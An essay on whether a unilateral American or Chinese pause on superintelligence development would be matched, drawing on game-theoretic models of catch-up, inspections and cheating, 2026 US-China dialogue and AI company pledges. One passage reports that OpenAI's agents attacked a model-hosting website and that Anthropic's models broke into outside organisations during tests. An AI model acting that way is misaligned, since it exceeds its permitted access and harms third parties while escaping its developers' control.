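The absence of public signs that China is racing to superintelligence is weak evidence, because its government is so secretive. A rival may race out of fear, ambition or both. If the leader stops, a frightened rival has less reason to race, but an ambitious one has more because first place is easier to reach. If China is not racing to superintelligence, it could match an American limit on it without giving up much, but doing so would change little.

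### The case against

People and money might leave a state that restricts AI development, as data centres left Singapore for Johor. Gomes argues that restricting access to AI models without providing a supervised alternative pushes activity into places with less oversight. He cites an American case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. He writes about access to models and chips, so his evidence applies only indirectly to a limit on training.

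How much AI development would move abroad depends on which state restricts it first. The United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15%, according to Epoch AI figures reported by Gomes. An American limit would leave developers few other places with enough chips, and the United States could also apply it to its companies' projects abroad. A similar limit in France would probably drive French projects out and have little effect elsewhere. However, researchers can move more easily than data centres, and they take their knowledge with them.

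A rival could also pretend to follow, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. AI is harder to count than missiles, although today's largest training runs are hard to hide because they need so many chips and so much electricity. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so a compute limit will probably become harder to check.

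Even if the main rival follows, others may not. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working on AI as capable as people, and warn that the least cautious developer could decide the outcome. Most of those projects had no realistic access to frontier compute, so this objection will matter more if the hardware gets cheaper.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models the effects of withholding a finished model from the public. In his baseline, sophisticated attackers find a substitute after about 1.05 years on average and defenders after about 1.43 years, so withholding delays defenders longer. A state that stopped developing models while others kept releasing them could also delay its own defenders, whom the limit is supposed to protect. Commey chose these values for illustration and stresses that they do not show release to be the better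 policy.

### How long could a leader stop alone?

A leader that stops also risks being overtaken. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how quickly that would happen. His follower starts six months behind and advances in two ways:

follower's monthly progress = its own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second term is diffusion, which is what the follower learns from the leader's work. In Gan's scenario δ is about 0.106, so diffusion alone closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month. After the leader halts, the follower has less to learn as the gap narrows, so it depends increasingly on its own slower research and needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag.

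In a simpler version with constant speeds, let u be the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader halts. Then

catch-up time = original lag × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

When u is 3.9, the lag roughly doubles. With no diffusion it stays the same, so a six-month lead lasts six months.

The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption, though. Gan took it and the six-month lag from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculated that the two would be consistent if diffusion supplied 81% of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured that share. If China relies less on American work than the 81% implies, it would catch up sooner after the United States stopped.

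In this scenario, the chance of a worldwide catastrophe is 80% if both states race. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months while continuing safety research, the chance falls to 29%, and if both pause for that long, it falls to 27%. A one-year pause therefore brings almost all of its benefit even if the other state doesn't follow. Following matters more for longer pauses. If both states stop for 24 months, the chance falls to 7%, but if the leader stopped alone for that long, the other state would overtake it.

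These results assume that the first state to finish developing its AI also ends the danger from the other's, for instance by intervening to stop it. Without that assumption, the leader's 12-month pause lowers the chance only from 99% to 94%, and even a shared 24-month pause leaves it at 79%. A government considering a pause would need some reason to think that finishing first would end the danger from the other state's AI.

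In Gan's model, some unilateral limits increase the risk of catastrophe. One is a monthly ceiling on the risk that the leader may run. The ceiling lowers the leader's own chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65% if the follower is ignored, but raises the worldwide chance from 80% to 97% when the follower is racing. It slows the leader most when its models are most capable, which lets a less careful follower catch up at the most dangerous stage. A limit that spreads the delay more evenly, with 5% of compute for capability research and 25% for safety research throughout, lowers the worldwide chance to 41%.

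Gan does not predict whether the follower would stop. He gives it a fixed path in these simulations, and in a separate game he chooses the payoffs himself. In the game, both states get 2.5 if they restrain and 1.0 if they race, while restraining alone pays 0.6. For a state that races alone,

payoff = (1 − chance of disaster) × (value of survival + value of control) − cost of development

With his numbers, the rival's payoff from racing alone is 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. This is higher than the 2.5 from mutual restraint, so the rival would not follow a state that restrained itself first. If the chance of disaster from one state racing were above 34% instead of 20%, the payoff from racing alone would fall below 2.5, and the rival would follow even without inspections.

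### What did Beijing and Washington show in 2026?

China already limits what its own AI companies may release. Since August 2023, its rules on generative AI have required a security assessment before a company offers the public a service that could influence public opinion, and China did not wait for another state to do the same. But the assessment is largely about forbidden content, including political content, and does not limit training. It shows that the Chinese government will delay its own companies' products to keep control at home, but not that it fears losing control of AI itself.

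Chinese leaders do speak about that danger. When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called for the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). But a country that is behind has less to lose from a shared limit, so Xi's enthusiasm for coordination is only weak evidence that he would give up a lead. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's armed forces also want AI to speed up military decisions.

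Trump has been clearer about how much he values a lead. "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" he declared in a statement that Rendall and colleagues cite. In Shenzhen he called AI "almost completely good", though he added that it had some bad elements and needed care. He also said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation or anything else that would "control or stifle" the technology. A government that values winning this highly is unlikely to stop first. If China stopped first, Trump would probably treat it as a victory and carry on.

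His policy has been less consistent than his language. He let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that the United States has not always acted as if it were in a race.

Some American politicians want to stop advanced AI development. VOA reports that in November, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and to ban superintelligence. Trump's party lost ground in that month's midterm elections, but such a law would still need his signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

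At their summit in September, Trump and Xi did at least agree to what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

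Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the United States and China would set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. He also expected them to exchange practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The details of the channel were still unsettled when the two countries' leaders met in Shenzhen, Veja reported.

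After that meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). According to VOA, no written statement from the talks contains this agreement, so other governments have only his account of it.

None of these steps limits the development of AI, but the dialogue could make it easier for one country to follow if the other later restricts its own development first. If American officials warned China of an accident through the incident channel and then stopped some training, China would have more reason to believe that the accident explained the halt. Shared tests would also help the two governments agree on how dangerous a model is. This depends on how much each is willing to reveal, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness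 in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that they remain divided over AI chips and export controls.

### Have AI companies followed one another?

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge, and under its new policy it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). It had evidently concluded that rivals might not follow, and that stopping alone could harm it too much.

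One AI company did pledge to follow another in taking a less demanding step. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committing the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, soon pledged to do the same, according to the Indian news agency ANI. Letting in outside evaluators may embarrass a company or delay a release, but it does not require the company to stop training, so the pledge is weak evidence that OpenAI would match a pause.

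Both companies had halted some work that summer. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), after its agents attacked a website that hosts AI models. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Anthropic's own models had broken into outside organisations during tests, so each company had its own reason to pause, regardless of what the other did.

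How companies behave is only a rough guide to what states would do. OpenAI and Anthropic are subject to the same American laws and can ask the government to impose a rule on both. China and the United States have no government above them, and each has to consider whether a lead in AI would give the other a military advantage.

### An unconditional limit, a deadline or inspections?

A government that wanted others to follow could stop frontier AI development and promise not to resume. This would be the most convincing evidence that it was worried, and it follows Osgood's advice to keep the first promise even without a response. It is also the riskiest choice. In the two-state game, the first mover gets 4 if the rival matches it and 0 if the rival does not, while each state gets 2 if both race. Going first is therefore better than racing only if the chance of being matched is above 50%. Other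 states may also doubt the promise, because a later government could withdraw it.

Alternatively, the limit could lapse on a fixed date unless the rival had matched it. Suppose the contest lasts two years and the limit lapses after six months. A rival that ignores it gets 5 for six months and then 2 for the remaining 18, which averages 2.75, less than the 4 it would get by matching. A rival that would ignore an unconditional limit might therefore match this one. If it still refuses, the first mover averages 1.5 instead of 0, so it needs only a 20% chance of being matched to make the attempt worthwhile.

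The calculation fails if six months of racing alone would give the rival a lasting lead, because its payoff would not then fall back to 2. In Gan's scenario, the follower needs 12 months to catch a halted leader, so a six-month limit would end before it caught up. A much closer rival would catch up before the limit ended.

A deadline also weakens the signal, since a state gives up less if it expects to restart soon. The two governments would also have to agree on what counts as matching. If the United States capped training at 10^26 FLOP, China could adopt the same cap without changing anything, because its largest training runs still appear to be well below that. An American president would have trouble presenting that as a Chinese concession. If each state instead promised not to exceed its own largest run so far, both would give something up, but China would have to accept staying behind.

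Neither design deals with hidden work. To cover it, the limit would have to depend on inspections. Gan describes one such proposal, the AI Futures Project's Plan A. Under this plan, the United States and China would promise in 2029 not to race each other to superintelligence, then halt frontier work from 2035 to 2040. They would declare their compute, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers could train models only in audited facilities.

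Inspectors could deter cheating without catching every violation. In Gan's game, a state that trains in secret gets 3.2 if it goes undetected and 1.0 if it is caught, the same as when both states race. With a 32% chance of being caught in time, cheating is worth 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5, the same as complying. At that detection rate, however, a state that did cheat would still succeed about two times in three.

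The inspections must also find a secret programme before it overtakes the other side, and in Gan's model this gets harder as the pause goes on. He assumes that both countries keep adding chips and double their compute every six months, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. The follower needs 12 months to catch up if it cheats at the beginning, 8.6 months if it cheats after a year and 5.7 months if it cheats after two years. Each state has to pay for more and more inspection, until the cost exceeds its gain from cooperating. The table shows when this happens in a planned 36-month pause.

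| Gan's assumptions | Last month in which both states still gain by cooperating |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never |
| A state needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
| Both states also commit to the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

The exact months depend on payoffs and costs that Gan chose for illustration, but the decline follows from the growth in compute. The two states could slow the decline by also limiting how many chips they install. Plan A's five-year pause would probably need such a limit or much cheaper inspections.

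Gan counts only the resources that inspections use, but governments may object more to what inspectors would learn about their military and commercial secrets. He cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security.

A limit that starts only after both sides accept inspections is an agreement, so it could not begin a cascade. A state acting alone could open some of its data centres to foreign inspectors before asking for anything in return. It could also limit its development for a few months and renew the limit only if its rival matched it and admitted inspectors too. This would be less risky for the state than an unconditional halt, and would give the rival better evidence of its restraint than a promise.
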